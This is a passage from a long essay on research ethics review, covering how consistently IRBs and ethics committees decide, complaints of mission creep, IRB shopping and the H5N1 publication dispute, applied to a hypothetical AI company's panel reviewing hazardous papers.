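PRIM&R's *Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) Continues Work* lists peer audits of boards' decisions, surveys of participants and mock protocols among GAO's suggestions. Surveys would transfer poorly to hazard review because the people it is meant to protect, such as a water plant's customers, don't know that anyone has reviewed a paper on their behalf. Mock submissions would transfer better. A company could have security experts write papers that each contain a known hazard, mix them with harmless ones and count how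 many of each the panel stopped. The counts would measure how well reviewers judge the hazards that papers disclose, but not how often authors leave hazards out.

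## Studies of whether review boards reach the same decisions

Researchers can test whether boards agree with each other by giving several boards the same study and comparing their decisions. This is much easier than finding out whether boards protect anyone. Consistency was also the first of Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure. If another panel would have cleared Ines's recipe, she lost six months because of which panel she happened to get.

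Abbott and Grady reviewed the research on American IRBs in 2011. According to *More Than Cheating* (Spellecy and May, 2012), the 43 studies in that review show that boards differ in how they apply the federal regulations, how long they take and what they decide.

### One protocol, many boards

McWilliams and colleagues followed a single genetic study through 31 American review boards. The boards rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review, which doesn't need a full meeting, and took 32 days on average. The other 24 sent it to the full board and took 82 days on average. The fastest board took 9 days and the slowest took 252.

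Other studies got approval more easily. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, tracked a quality-improvement project at 14 sites. Twelve boards gave it expedited review, and approval took 14 days on average. The boards differed over consent, which 11 sites had to document and three did not. The longest delay was before submission, which took investigators an average of 45 days. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and conflicting readings of the rules may have delayed the investigators.

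When boards ask for changes, they often focus on the documents participants read. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two protocols through many boards and found that the requested changes mostly concerned consent documents. Final decisions took 0 to 139 days.

Investigators' reports of inconsistent decisions probably exaggerate the problem, because those whose studies passed without trouble have little reason to write about the process. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006), in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, point out that much of the British evidence came from investigators who had sent one study to many committees and written about it after a frustrating experience.

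### What counts as risky for a child

A survey avoids this problem because the researchers choose the cases. For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 chairs of American boards, 84% of those eligible, and asked them to classify the risk of procedures performed on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. If a study offers the child no direct benefit, federal rules forbid boards from approving anything riskier than "a minor increase over minimal risk". The last column therefore shows how many chairs thought a procedure too risky to approve without a direct benefit to the child.

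| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography (a test of muscles and nerves) | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |
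| Lumbar puncture without sedation | 2% | 16% | 78% |

The rest answered "don't know". Among chairs who gave a definite answer about electromyography, 100 could have approved it and 77 could not. Two of these chairs picked at random would disagree 49% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses differ.

Even when most chairs agreed, they may have been wrong. The regulations define minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine examinations. Shah and colleagues note that a child faces about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death in a single car trip across town at rush hour, yet 59% of chairs considered the drug study with the same risk too dangerous to count as minimal risk. Nineteen chairs counted paying the child as a direct benefit, contrary to official guidance.

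The chairs answered alone, by telephone, and a board's discussion might have corrected some of their answers. But a chair often decides whether a study needs a full discussion, and the sorting officer at Ines's company has the same power.

### Different objections to the same study

England's Health Research Authority oversees 67 research ethics committees and regularly sends one real application to about 20 of them. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes from two of these exercises.

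In one study, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine asked for changes or more information, and six rejected the trial. Together they raised 130 issues, but only eight of these came up in more than half of the committees. In the other, 20 committees considered a study of boxes intended to make it safer for babies to sleep beside their parents. Fifteen asked for changes or information, and five rejected the study. They raised 87 issues, 14 of which came up in at least half of the committees. One of the 14 was minor errors in the participant leaflet, such as typing and formatting mistakes.

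Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee by the share of its issues that most other committees had also raised. The averages were 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial and 0.35 for the sleeping boxes. The score is a questionable measure of quality, since it falls when a committee notices a real danger that the others missed. But the low averages show that a researcher can learn little from one committee about what the next will want.

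The committees knew that these were exercises, and they couldn't question the researchers. In a third, more realistic case, Gale and colleagues submitted a trial of blood transfusion practices in premature babies to 12 committees, which believed it was an ordinary application. One approved it, one refused it and ten asked for written responses. After reading the responses, eight of the ten approved the trial, so nine of the 12 eventually approved it, though only one had at first. Besides making researchers feel better about a decision, voice may remove disagreements that arise because reviewers lack information.

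### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often boards agree is a poor way to measure consistency, because boards that decide at random also agree some of the time. Suppose two boards read the same 100 papers, each flags 10 as hazardous, and they agree on 4 of those:

| | Board B flags | Board B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Board A clears | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

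The boards agree on 4 + 84 = 88 papers, which sounds impressive. But if each had flagged 10 papers at random, they would both have flagged about 1 (0.1 × 0.1 × 100) and both cleared about 81 (0.9 × 0.9 × 100), so they would have agreed on 82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the boards achieve:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

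A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. These boards get a third of the way.

Raw agreement is most misleading when hazards are rare. A board that cleared all 100 papers without reading them would agree with Board A on 90, which is more than Board B does. If each board flagged two papers, with no overlap, they would agree on the other 96 and have a kappa slightly below zero. Most papers at an AI company are presumably harmless, so its managers could report very high agreement between reviewers who never flagged the same paper.

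Angell and colleagues used kappa to compare the decisions of three English committees that each reviewed the same 18 applications within a year. The researchers mixed copies of these applications in with ordinary ones, and applicants received only one committee's letter. All three committees made the same decision on 11 applications. When the researchers counted the single outright approval as a request for changes, any two committees agreed about 76% of the time, but the committees requested changes so often that chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement. Kappa was 0.286. With only 18 applications, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.73, so agreement may have been anywhere from no better than chance to quite good.

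When one answer dominates, chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is 0.85 for the two boards in the example, compared with a kappa of 0.33. The choice of statistic can change the conclusion. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), annotators judged whether points made by human reviewers of scientific papers were correct. They agreed 84.7% of the time, which gave a kappa of 0.12 ("slight") and an AC1 of 0.81 ("almost perfect").

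A company could honestly publish whichever number it liked, but it would be more useful to tell researchers how often a second panel flags a paper that the first has flagged. In the example, this happens 40% of the time.

### Disagreement about AI papers

In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested whether review committees reach the same decisions by sending a random 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that, of 882 papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other 22, with only three in common. The committees agreed on 95.6% of papers, compared with 95.0% expected by chance, giving a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of about 0.11. Random flagging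 would have produced fewer than one shared paper on average, so the flags were not purely random. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13% of the time.

The low agreement may not be specific to ethics. The same committees agreed much more about which papers to accept, with a kappa of about a third, but they accepted more than a fifth of the papers. When they chose a few papers for special prominence, one committee picked 29 and the other 25, again with three in common, and kappa fell to about 0.08. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing the best papers may be more subjective than scoring them. Still, the comparison suggests that reviewers have trouble agreeing on any small group of exceptional papers, whether they are chosen for their quality or for ethical concerns.

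Raising a flag only meant requesting another opinion, and flags covered ethical concerns in general, so these figures don't show how often hazard panels would disagree about a refusal. The specialist ethics reviewers who gave those opinions also had trouble agreeing. In its retrospective on that year's process, NeurIPS listed among its continuing challenges getting them to agree on what counts as an ethical issue and when authors have dealt with it.

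*CyberDualEval* (2026) is closer to Ines's subject. Three annotators scored 430 items for a test of the dual-use cyber risks of language models. Pairs of annotators gave the same score 52.5% of the time and scores no more than one band apart 86.8% of the time. A version of kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones was 0.65. That is respectable, but on the Meselson Center's grid, a difference of one band can determine whether a paper is published or withheld.

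### Defensible and arbitrary differences

Boards can have good reasons to disagree. Spellecy and May expect some variation because state laws, institutional policies and local concerns differ. A procedure may be riskier at a small clinic than at a large hospital. Sensible people may also weigh limited evidence differently. Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* treats such disagreement as an opportunity to argue in public and move toward a consensus.

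However, local conditions can't explain much of the disagreement in the best studies. The chairs in Shah's study judged the same hypothetical children under the same federal rules, and the committees in Angell's all served one English health region. Some of the remaining disagreement is moral. The three committees that refused the transfusion trial all objected to its opt-out consent, under which babies would take part unless their parents declined. Two thought such consent was wrong in any randomised trial. Gale and colleagues disagreed, but they understood the objection and saw that it followed from a principle.

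Other differences are harder to defend. In the herbal medicine exercise, committees disagreed about what "storage" of human tissue meant under a British statute. Researchers are entitled to one answer to that question. Trace and Kolstoe also found that committees whose minutes recorded similar discussions reached different decisions for no clear reason.

A researcher would struggle to tell whether a difference between two boards' decisions is defensible or arbitrary. In Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns*, an investigator named Petersen describes a study that one board considered too risky while another gave it expedited review. She saw no good justification for the difference and blamed the boards' inexperience with such studies. She may have been right, but she couldn't tell from the decisions alone whether the cautious board knew something about its own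 patients. Ines knows even less, because she gets one decision from one panel. If a rival company publishes a similar recipe, its reviewers may have been careless, or they may have known that a software fix was coming.

Spellecy and May object mainly to decisions that look arbitrary and aren't explained. They draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who argued that a legal system is in trouble when it can't communicate its requirements, since people can't follow rules that are contradictory or unknown to them. Spellecy and May conclude that inconsistency threatens a board's normative legitimacy as well as its reputation. Raz's test supports the same conclusion. If the decision on Ines's paper depends on who came to the meeting, she has little reason to expect that deferring to the panel will protect water plants better than relying on her own judgement.

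A company could test whether its panels differ in strictness or are just inconsistent by giving the same paper to two panels, and then to each panel again some months later with different members. If one panel is consistently stricter, the two probably have different standards, which managers can discuss and settle. If a panel decides differently the second time, the outcome depends on luck. In Angell's study, one committee refused five applications and the others refused two each, which may reflect different standards, but no committee saw the same application twice.

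Local differences in decisions are harder to justify for hazard reviewers than for IRBs, because a dangerous method published anywhere is available everywhere. But hazard reviewers' uncertainty is more understandable, since Shah and colleagues could compare the risks of a drug study with those of a car trip, while there are no statistics on a kind of attack that hasn't happened yet.

### Remedies

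Because Nicholls and colleagues found no controlled trial of any review procedure, the evidence for every remedy is indirect.

The most popular remedy for inconsistent decisions is to have one board review a multi-site study for all the sites. American regulations have required this for most federally funded studies since 2020. There is a good case that this is more efficient. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (2012) identified multi-site research as the one area where review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, some boards accepted an earlier board's approval without reviewing the study again, and the investigators thought that already having one approval when they applied to other boards had reduced the number of changes that boards requested.

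But using a single board removes the contradictions between boards without making the decision less arbitrary. If 37% of chairs would permit a drug study and 59% would forbid it, letting one of them decide means the study goes ahead at every site or at none, and investigators no longer see that another chair would have decided differently. An AI company with one panel is already in this position. Ines will never receive two conflicting letters, but the panel might still decide differently if it reviewed the same project again.

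Using two panels also has drawbacks. In the example of 100 papers, withholding every paper that either board flags would stop 16, while withholding only those that both flag would stop four. The first rule gives the more cautious board a veto, which is similar to the problem of timid reviewers that James Diggans complained about. The second would release 12 papers that one board thought hazardous. A company could instead use a second panel only for papers that the first wants to cut or withhold. This would correct needless refusals but miss hazards that the first panel overlooked.

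Written reasons would at least let researchers see what kind of disagreement they faced. Spellecy and May propose a "presumption of adequacy", under which a board must show that a change to a consent form is needed, not just that its members prefer other wording. This would probably eliminate many objections that only one committee raises. A hazard panel could adopt the rule even if it had to keep some reasons secret, because reviewers could record those reasons for whoever hears an appeal. Written reasons don't guarantee consistency, though, since the English committees recorded theirs on a common template and still disagreed.

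Stricter rules would make decisions more uniform, but a board that follows an algorithm ignores morally relevant details. A board that uses discretion can consider those details, but its decisions will be inconsistent. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* calls this the decision-maker's dilemma and compares ethics review with criminal sentencing, where judges face the same choice.

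Boards can use precedent to make their decisions more consistent. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends that boards compile summaries of decided cases, so that outcomes don't change when members do and researchers can see which kinds of study pass. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, which considers the use of medical records in England and Wales, adopted such a model. At Ohio State University, a policy committee does something similar when the university's own boards reach different decisions. In Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*, an official named Hedrick says such a difference raises the question of whether one board is approving research that is too risky.

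A file of hazardous papers would be worth stealing, so a company could show researchers a version without technical details, such as "recipe removed because it worked without expert help; released after eight months, when a fix was available". This would still help Ines predict the panel's decision before she spent a year on a project. The precedents would also go out of date quickly, since a recipe that was harmless when only experts could follow it may become dangerous once a freely available model can follow it unaided.

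Calibration cases, which several panels judge separately and then discuss, are the remedy with the longest record. The English committees have done more than 20 of these exercises. Their decisions have broadly become more consistent over the years, though their reasons still vary widely. The exercises may have helped, but the authority also introduced templates, guidance and training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the exercises.

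Panels that calibrate only against each other may learn to agree on the wrong answer, as most of Shah's chairs did about the drug study. A company can avoid this for at least one part of the judgement by choosing cases that independent testers have already tried. The reviewers would estimate whether an amateur could use a recipe like Ines's, then learn whether the testers had managed it.

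## Complaints that ethics boards exceed their remit

Even if every panel would have cut her recipe, Ines could still ask what gave any of them the right to decide. Since the 1960s, researchers have complained both about how IRBs decide, for example slowly or without understanding the research, and about what IRBs claim the right to decide. Better procedure might satisfy researchers who make the first complaint, but those who make the second want boards to leave their work alone.

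### From medical experiments to interviews

Ethics review began in medicine. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag, 2009) describes a cancer researcher who injected cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital without explaining the experiment or asking for consent. In 1966 the US Public Health Service began to require review by an investigator's colleagues before it would award a research grant. Dael Wolfle, who had helped to write the recommendation behind this policy, later said that it was never meant to cover surveys or questionnaires. James Shannon, the director of the National Institutes of Health, disagreed, and thought the real trouble came from behavioural scientists who asked insecure people about their sex lives.

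Officials consulted social scientists. The sociologist Gresham Sykes reported that participants at a meeting in June 1966 feared that committees would be overzealous, would lack the knowledge to judge specialised work and might be used in faculty feuds. These objections mostly concern how boards would decide, but the anthropologist Margaret Mead rejected the boards' claim to jurisdiction. "Anthropological research does not have subjects," she wrote, because anthropologists worked with informants in an atmosphere of trust. The Public Health Service still extended review to the behavioural and social sciences that December.

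After the Tuskegee scandal of 1972, the Senate investigated medical abuses and experiments in behaviour modification, but its bill covered "behavioral research" in general. Schrag concludes from the archives that officials included social science deliberately but without much thought. They spent little time finding out what social scientists actually did, and relied on hypothetical cases. No scandal in social science had prompted them to include it.

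In 1981 the health department narrowed its rules by exempting most interviews and surveys that posed little risk, and in 1991 other federal agencies adopted its regulations as the "Common Rule". Babb found that social researchers were nevertheless regulated much more heavily from the late 1990s, without any new rules. Universities responded to federal enforcement over medical scandals by adopting the most cautious reading of the regulations, and began to review exempt projects and projects without federal funding. Many also stopped letting researchers decide whether their own projects were exempt, reasoning that researchers had an interest in the answer.

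Universities hired staff to do this work. By 2007, more than half of the respondents to a survey of the field said their office had at least three full-time employees, and the median board at an academic medical centre cost $781,224 a year. Babb attributes the growth to federal auditors, who mainly check whether a board followed its procedures and kept records, not whether it decided wisely. Full-time staff are better at record-keeping than busy professors. An IRB office therefore risks more from a missing form than from a study that never happens, so it has a reason to demand more forms even if its staff are conscientious. Administrators later promoted a more flexible approach, which Babb says gave some sociologists and anthropologists much-needed relief.

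### The case against the boards

Critics call the spread of a review body's demands beyond its original purpose "mission creep". The Illinois white paper, which a panel of researchers and others produced in the mid-2000s, did much to popularise the phrase. It argued that when boards spend their time on paperwork and harmless studies, they have less time for dangerous ones. The same argument would apply equally to a hazard panel that read every paper its company produced. The white paper's lead author, C. K. Gunsalus, also argued that most work in oral history, journalism and English lay outside the boards' jurisdiction, according to the Illinois News Bureau. She wanted university departments to oversee surveys and informational interviews, and an effective complaint system to deal with misconduct.

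In *Ethics Creep*, Haggerty (2004) drew on his experience as a member of a Canadian board to describe how boards were expanding to cover new activities and regulating those they already covered more intensely. He noted that journalists could gather the same kind of knowledge without a board's permission. In *Accommodating Ethical Review*, Haggerty (2005) proposed that review is reasonable only if it serves an important social purpose and no less onerous method would achieve that purpose. He doubted that the review of social science met either condition, because nobody had clearly demonstrated a need for it and he suspected that training, professional codes and exemptions for low-risk fields would protect participants just as well.

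*The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (Schrag, 2011) collects complaints from many disciplines. Irena Grugulis wanted to observe how people at a computer games company learned their skills. Her committee asked for written consent from about 250 workers, and from every barista and waitress who served her and her informants. It relented after a long correspondence. Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers to understand the causes of terrorism, but his committee held that prisoners could not freely consent. Anyone who knew a little about ethnography could have told Grugulis's committee that its demand was unworkable. Atran's committee had a serious reason, but he disagreed about how much that reason should weigh against preventing future bombings.

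Schrag's main objection to the boards' jurisdiction is that policymakers justify review with abuses in medicine, and nobody has shown a similar pattern in social science. Stuart Plattner, who handled human-subjects issues at the National Science Foundation from 1993 to 2006, never learned of anyone harmed by taking part in anthropological research. Schrag thinks boards don't deserve credit for this record, because such harm would have been absent without them too. The boards' interventions may also do harm. In a survey of ethnographers that he cites, 8% thought the changes their committees recommended would protect informants, while 32% thought the changes would hurt them.

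Boards can also go beyond ethics and judge research design. *Balancing Uncertain Risks and Benefits in Human Subjects Research* (Barke, 2005) quotes official guidance that a study too flawed to produce reliable information is unethical, because it inconveniences participants for nothing. This is sensible for a hopeless study, but every study has flaws, so the argument has no obvious limit. In 1993, members of an American Psychological Association committee disagreed about whether boards should judge technical quality at all. Their paper, *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues), explains that a badly designed trial of a drug for a fatal illness could waste a great deal of money and effort, but strict drug-trial standards could cause problems for researchers in other fields.

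*Regulating Creativity* points out that the IRB system is the only regulatory system in American universities with direct power to stop, delay or change research. Some critics think boards use this power to censor. The board at Brigham Young University blocked a questionnaire about gay Mormons' attitudes to their church, while the board at Idaho State University saw no problem with the same design. In San Francisco, a university board stopped a study of shops that illegally sold single cigarettes, arguing that the researchers would give clerks an occasion to break the law, but the refusal mainly protected the shops. If Ines's paper also made her company's model look unsafe, the panel could suppress an embarrassing result and still truthfully say that the paper contained a hazard.

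In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), the law professor Carl Schneider argues that the whole system of ethics review, including review of medical research, does more harm than good. The AAUP, an association of American professors, gives the example of researchers who wanted to observe treatment for substance abuse. They needed nine approvals, which took nearly 18 months and 17% of their budget, and they said the changes the boards demanded made no discernible difference to participants' protection. Schneider may be right, but nobody has measured how much harm boards prevent, so the evidence can't establish his claim.

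### The case for the boards

The Brooklyn cancer researcher was highly respected and believed the injections were safe. He avoided the word "cancer" because he thought it would upset the patients unnecessarily. Sincere and able scientists can badly misjudge what other people would agree to, which is a reason to have someone else check.

Schrag accepts that social scientists sometimes hurt people too. The sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh studied the underground earnings of people in a Chicago housing project and naively shared some of his notes with two powerful residents, who used them to extort money from their neighbours. A board that asked who would see the notes might have prevented this. Few such cases are known, but there may be others, since the National Academies observe that problems in social research have generally received less media attention than those in medical experiments.

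*Response to Schrag* (2012) argues that ethics committees' role in improving ethical practice can justify them, and that practical questions, such as whether their members have enough expertise, are separate. On this view, an incompetent committee should get better members rather than be abolished. *Social science and ethics review* (2012) also treats the dispute as one of practice rather than principle, although it agrees with Schrag that evidence of the benefits is lacking.

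The two questions are harder to separate than these replies suggest. If committees exist to improve practice and can't do so, they lose their justification. *Creeping Ethical Regulation and the Strangling of Research* asks how any ethics committee, even one with the authority, could have the expertise to judge whether a topic is worth the risk and whether a design is effective.

Complaints are also a biased sample of what boards do. Barke cites a 1998 report on 491 American boards that carried out about 284,000 reviews in a year. He notes that boards refuse few proposals outright, though one study found that they approved fewer than a fifth as submitted. Schrag, who collected material on the ethics review of social science from several countries, found roughly 50 noteworthy items a year. Even if each item described a separate injustice, they would amount to a tiny fraction of all reviews.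 This comparison favors the boards, however, because many of those reviews concerned medicine, most aggrieved researchers never publish their stories, and some abandon a project before any board sees it.

T. Gregory Barrett and Jim Vander Putten of the University of Arkansas at Little Rock sought out frustrated researchers. All 12 in their study strongly believed in ethics boards' role in protecting participants, according to Relias Media's *Social scientists take issue with IRB aversion to risk*. Their complaints mostly concerned delay and excessive caution. One had permission to study a corporation for a limited period and lost the opportunity because his board repeatedly put the review on hold. Some, however, thought boards had exceeded their remit by judging research methods. Twelve people are too few to represent a profession, and the boards' firmest opponents may not have wanted to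 talk to Vander Putten, who chaired one himself.

Whether researchers object to how boards decide or to what they decide seems to depend on the field. Medical researchers complain mostly about delay and inconsistency. Haggerty suggests that they have resigned themselves to review because their profession has a long record of physically harming participants. Historians and journalists are more likely to deny that boards should review their work at all. Social scientists make both complaints, but many want review improved rather than abolished. The AAUP's *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, for example, asked boards to better account for the variety of academic research and stop mistakenly applying medical standards to social science.

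Complaints about how boards decide can also turn into complaints about their jurisdiction. Schrag says researchers often cooperate eagerly at first but lose their goodwill after an irrelevant training course or an unworkable demand. Ines might start to question her panel's right to judge a recipe only after it spent two weeks correcting her grammar.

### Cheating as evidence against the rules

Spellecy and May argue that when researchers cheat, the system may be partly at fault. They cite surveys in which clinical researchers admitted to omissions and outright lies, and describe "IRB shopping", in which researchers submit a study to one board after another until one approves it. Researchers say they don't comply because boards are slow, make unreasonable demands that can damage a study's design, and apply unclear rules.

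Legal philosophy has long linked a legal system's legitimacy to its ability to guide behaviour. Spellecy and May describe two versions of this link. The uncontroversial version is that a system shouldn't require people to do what they can't, which covers H.L.A. Hart's point about contradictory or unknown rules. The controversial version, for which they cite Hans Kelsen, is that a system's legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to it accept it, as shown by whether they comply.

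Spellecy and May then find these defects in the regulations. Some rules are too detailed. For example, a vaccine trial in prisons may need approval from the health secretary and a notice in the Federal Register, as well as a board with a prisoners' representative. Other rules are too vague. The regulations require "additional safeguards" for adults who can't understand the decision to take part in research, but don't say what these should be, so a study at several sites may have to satisfy several interpretations. They conclude that misbehaviour may reflect a deeper problem than cheating, though they don't condone it or claim that every case has an excuse.

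This is a good reason to re-examine the rules, but cheating is weak evidence that they lack legitimacy, because nobody knows how common it is. According to the headline of a 2006 news report cited in Spellecy and May's notes, a federal agency decided not to regulate IRB shopping because it appeared uncommon.

Deliberate cheating is also poor evidence that rules are unclear, since a researcher has to know what a board wants to deceive it. Schrag describes an anthropologist, Mary Gray, who studied the sexual identities of minors and didn't want to be required to get their parents' permission. She exaggerated the danger of asking the parents and won approval, so she evidently understood her board well. Unclear rules should instead produce honest mistakes and conflicting decisions. There is good evidence that boards' decisions conflict, but it doesn't depend on cheating.

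Judging a board's legitimacy by whether researchers accept it confuses perceived legitimacy with normative legitimacy. Many people evade taxes, but this alone doesn't show that the state has no right to collect them. Boards also exist to protect participants, whose acceptance should matter at least as much as the researchers'. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study would presumably have resented a board that stopped it, but their resentment would not have shown that the board lacked legitimacy.

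It matters more which rules researchers break. Haggerty suspects that they mostly evade review when harmless research doesn't fit the formal requirements. If so, that is a reason to change the requirements. But if researchers evade boards that are about to stop a dangerous study, the boards may be doing their job. Spellecy and May mention a trial whose investigators reportedly withdrew it from one institution just before the board rejected it, so that they would not have to tell the other boards about a rejection. The investigators could easily be at fault in that case.

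IRB shopping works because boards disagree. In the survey by Shah and colleagues, 37% of chairs would have permitted a drug study in healthy children. An investigator who approached three such chairs at random would therefore have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one who would permit it:

1 − 0.63³ ≈ 0.75

The chance would be the same whether the lenient or the strict chairs were right. For emergency research without consent, American regulations require investigators to tell the other boards about a rejection, and extending this rule would make shopping for a board harder. AI companies would struggle to copy the rule, because warning rival companies' panels about Ines's paper would reveal part of what she had found.

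### What the revised Common Rule changed

In 2015, US regulators proposed to remove much social research from ethics boards' oversight. Social Science Space (2015) called the proposal a big step forward, partly because it would let participants, even prisoners, judge risks for themselves. The final version came out in January 2017, and Social Science Space's *Common Rule Reform* (2017) called it "A Botched Job".

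The final version did narrow review. Oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship no longer count as "research" under the regulations when they focus directly on the specific people they describe. It also widened the exemptions for surveys, interviews and harmless behavioural experiments with adults, and ended yearly re-review for most low-risk studies. But the 2015 proposal would have excluded many surveys and interviews from the regulations, whereas the final version only exempts them, sometimes on condition that a board checks the privacy protections.

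Researchers may still need permission to do exempt studies. Before the rule was revised, Babb had to apply for an exemption to do the research for her book about IRBs, and staff in the IRB office reviewed her application. The revised rule lets universities keep requiring such applications, and Babb does not consider the rule a major departure from the old system.

Nobody appears to have counted complaints before and after the change, so it is unclear whether they fell. *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review* had reported some progress before the change, five years after the Illinois white paper, though Esther Thorson of the Missouri School of Journalism still called the national situation in her field "a fairly horrendous problem".

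Complaints continue in Britain. Shore's *The bureaucratization of ethical integrity* (2024) lists mission creep and a one-size-fits-all approach among the difficulties anthropologists face with university committees. Kasstan and Pearson's *Ethical committee frameworks and processes used to evaluate humanities research require reform* (2024) reached the conclusion in its title after a national consultation. Social Science Space's *Deregulating Social Science Research Ethics* (2015) argues that the American system spread because countries whose scientists collaborated with Americans had to regulate research similarly. But the Common Rule doesn't directly govern most British research, so British complaints help little in judging its revision.

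### When the dispute is over jurisdiction

Officials gave social scientists a hearing in 1966 and then overruled them. The Surgeon General later wrote that the new policy addressed the sociologists' concerns, but Schrag notes that he offered no evidence that any sociologist agreed. A chance to comment on how a board should work does little to reassure a researcher who thinks it should not review her research at all. Murphy's finding that fair procedure did not reduce dismissive defiance is consistent with this.

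A considerate panel can exceed its authority without noticing. If Ines's panel politely invites her to discuss whether she should have used a larger sample, it assumes that her sample size is within its remit. Under Raz's test, an authority may have the right to decide one question but not another. The panel may judge better than Ines whether criminals could use her recipe, but this gives it no authority over her statistics or her criticism of the company's products.

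AI researchers could borrow Schrag's argument and say that no published paper has yet helped anyone poison a water supply. The panel would have a better answer than a board that reviews interviews, because it could show by testing that the recipe works. It could not give that answer if it insisted on reviewing Ines's history of attacks that newspapers had already described. By Haggerty's test, it would have to show that reviewing such work served an important purpose that nothing less burdensome could achieve.

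A company could list the papers the panel may not review and the changes it may not demand, but someone would still have to apply these limits. American universities stopped letting researchers decide whether their own studies were exempt from review, because researchers had an interest in the answer. An author who answers "no" to the first question on the Meselson Center's form has a similar interest. The panel has an interest too, since its members are more likely to be blamed for missing a hazard than for delaying a paper needlessly. The company could let authors exempt papers in listed categories, check a random sample of those papers, and have someone outside the panel settle disputes about its remit.

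Too wide a remit may also lead to arbitrary punishment. Haggerty warns that when researchers routinely ignore rules they consider unnecessary, the few who get punished tend to be the most vulnerable or marginal. If Ines's whole team leaves trivial hazards off the form, a manager who wants to punish her for some other reason can always cite an omission.

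## Reviews of dangerous biology whose reasons cannot be published

Researchers expect a fair authority to explain its decisions, but reviewers of dangerous biology must keep some of their reasons secret, because a full account of why a finding is dangerous may teach someone how to use it. An IRB that asks for a clearer consent form doesn't have this problem, since its letter would do no harm if a stranger read it. Biologists have faced this conflict for much longer than AI researchers have, most publicly over two papers on influenza.

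### The two influenza papers

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, reviewed two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both papers suggested that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, and so might one day cause a human pandemic. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board thought health officials needed to know this but feared the details would help someone make such a virus. It recommended publishing both papers without those details.

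The advice was not binding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with it in December, and the journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals had accepted the cuts only on condition that the government create a way to share the missing details. At the end of March the board was still calling for such a system, which it said raised complex questions, many of them legal. Without one, cutting the details would have kept them from scientists who track outbreaks as well as from terrorists. Ines's panel has likewise kept details from the plant operators.

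Influenza researchers had meanwhile agreed to a voluntary pause in this kind of work. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting of experts, who favoured publication. Kawaoka said that he and Fouchier had explained there why they did the experiments and wanted to share the results. He also said that their data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild had clarified the threat, but he wouldn't describe the data because they were confidential. The two scientists then revised their papers.

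The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. It questioned both authors, heard from journal editors, influenza experts and health officials, and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NIH accepted this advice in April. Fouchier still couldn't submit his revised paper to *Science* because the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop him, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012).

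The board published the reasoning of both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future and might improve the monitoring of outbreaks, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could help someone do harm soon, and that existing monitoring was too weak to benefit quickly. A review body can evidently explain much of its reasoning in public without revealing the hazard. But the board also relied on unpublished data about the virus and on the classified briefing, so outsiders could follow its argument but could not check it.

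### The case against Leventhal's criteria

The board did best on accuracy and correctability. Its account of the first review mentions no discussion with the authors, but the board said their later clarifications helped prompt the second. As in the English transfusion trial, hearing the authors may have resolved a disagreement caused by missing information. The papers had also changed, so nobody can say how much the hearing contributed. The board corrected itself within about four months, but the authors had no formal appeal, and the same board made both decisions. It took an international meeting and heavy press attention to reopen the question, and Ines could count on neither.

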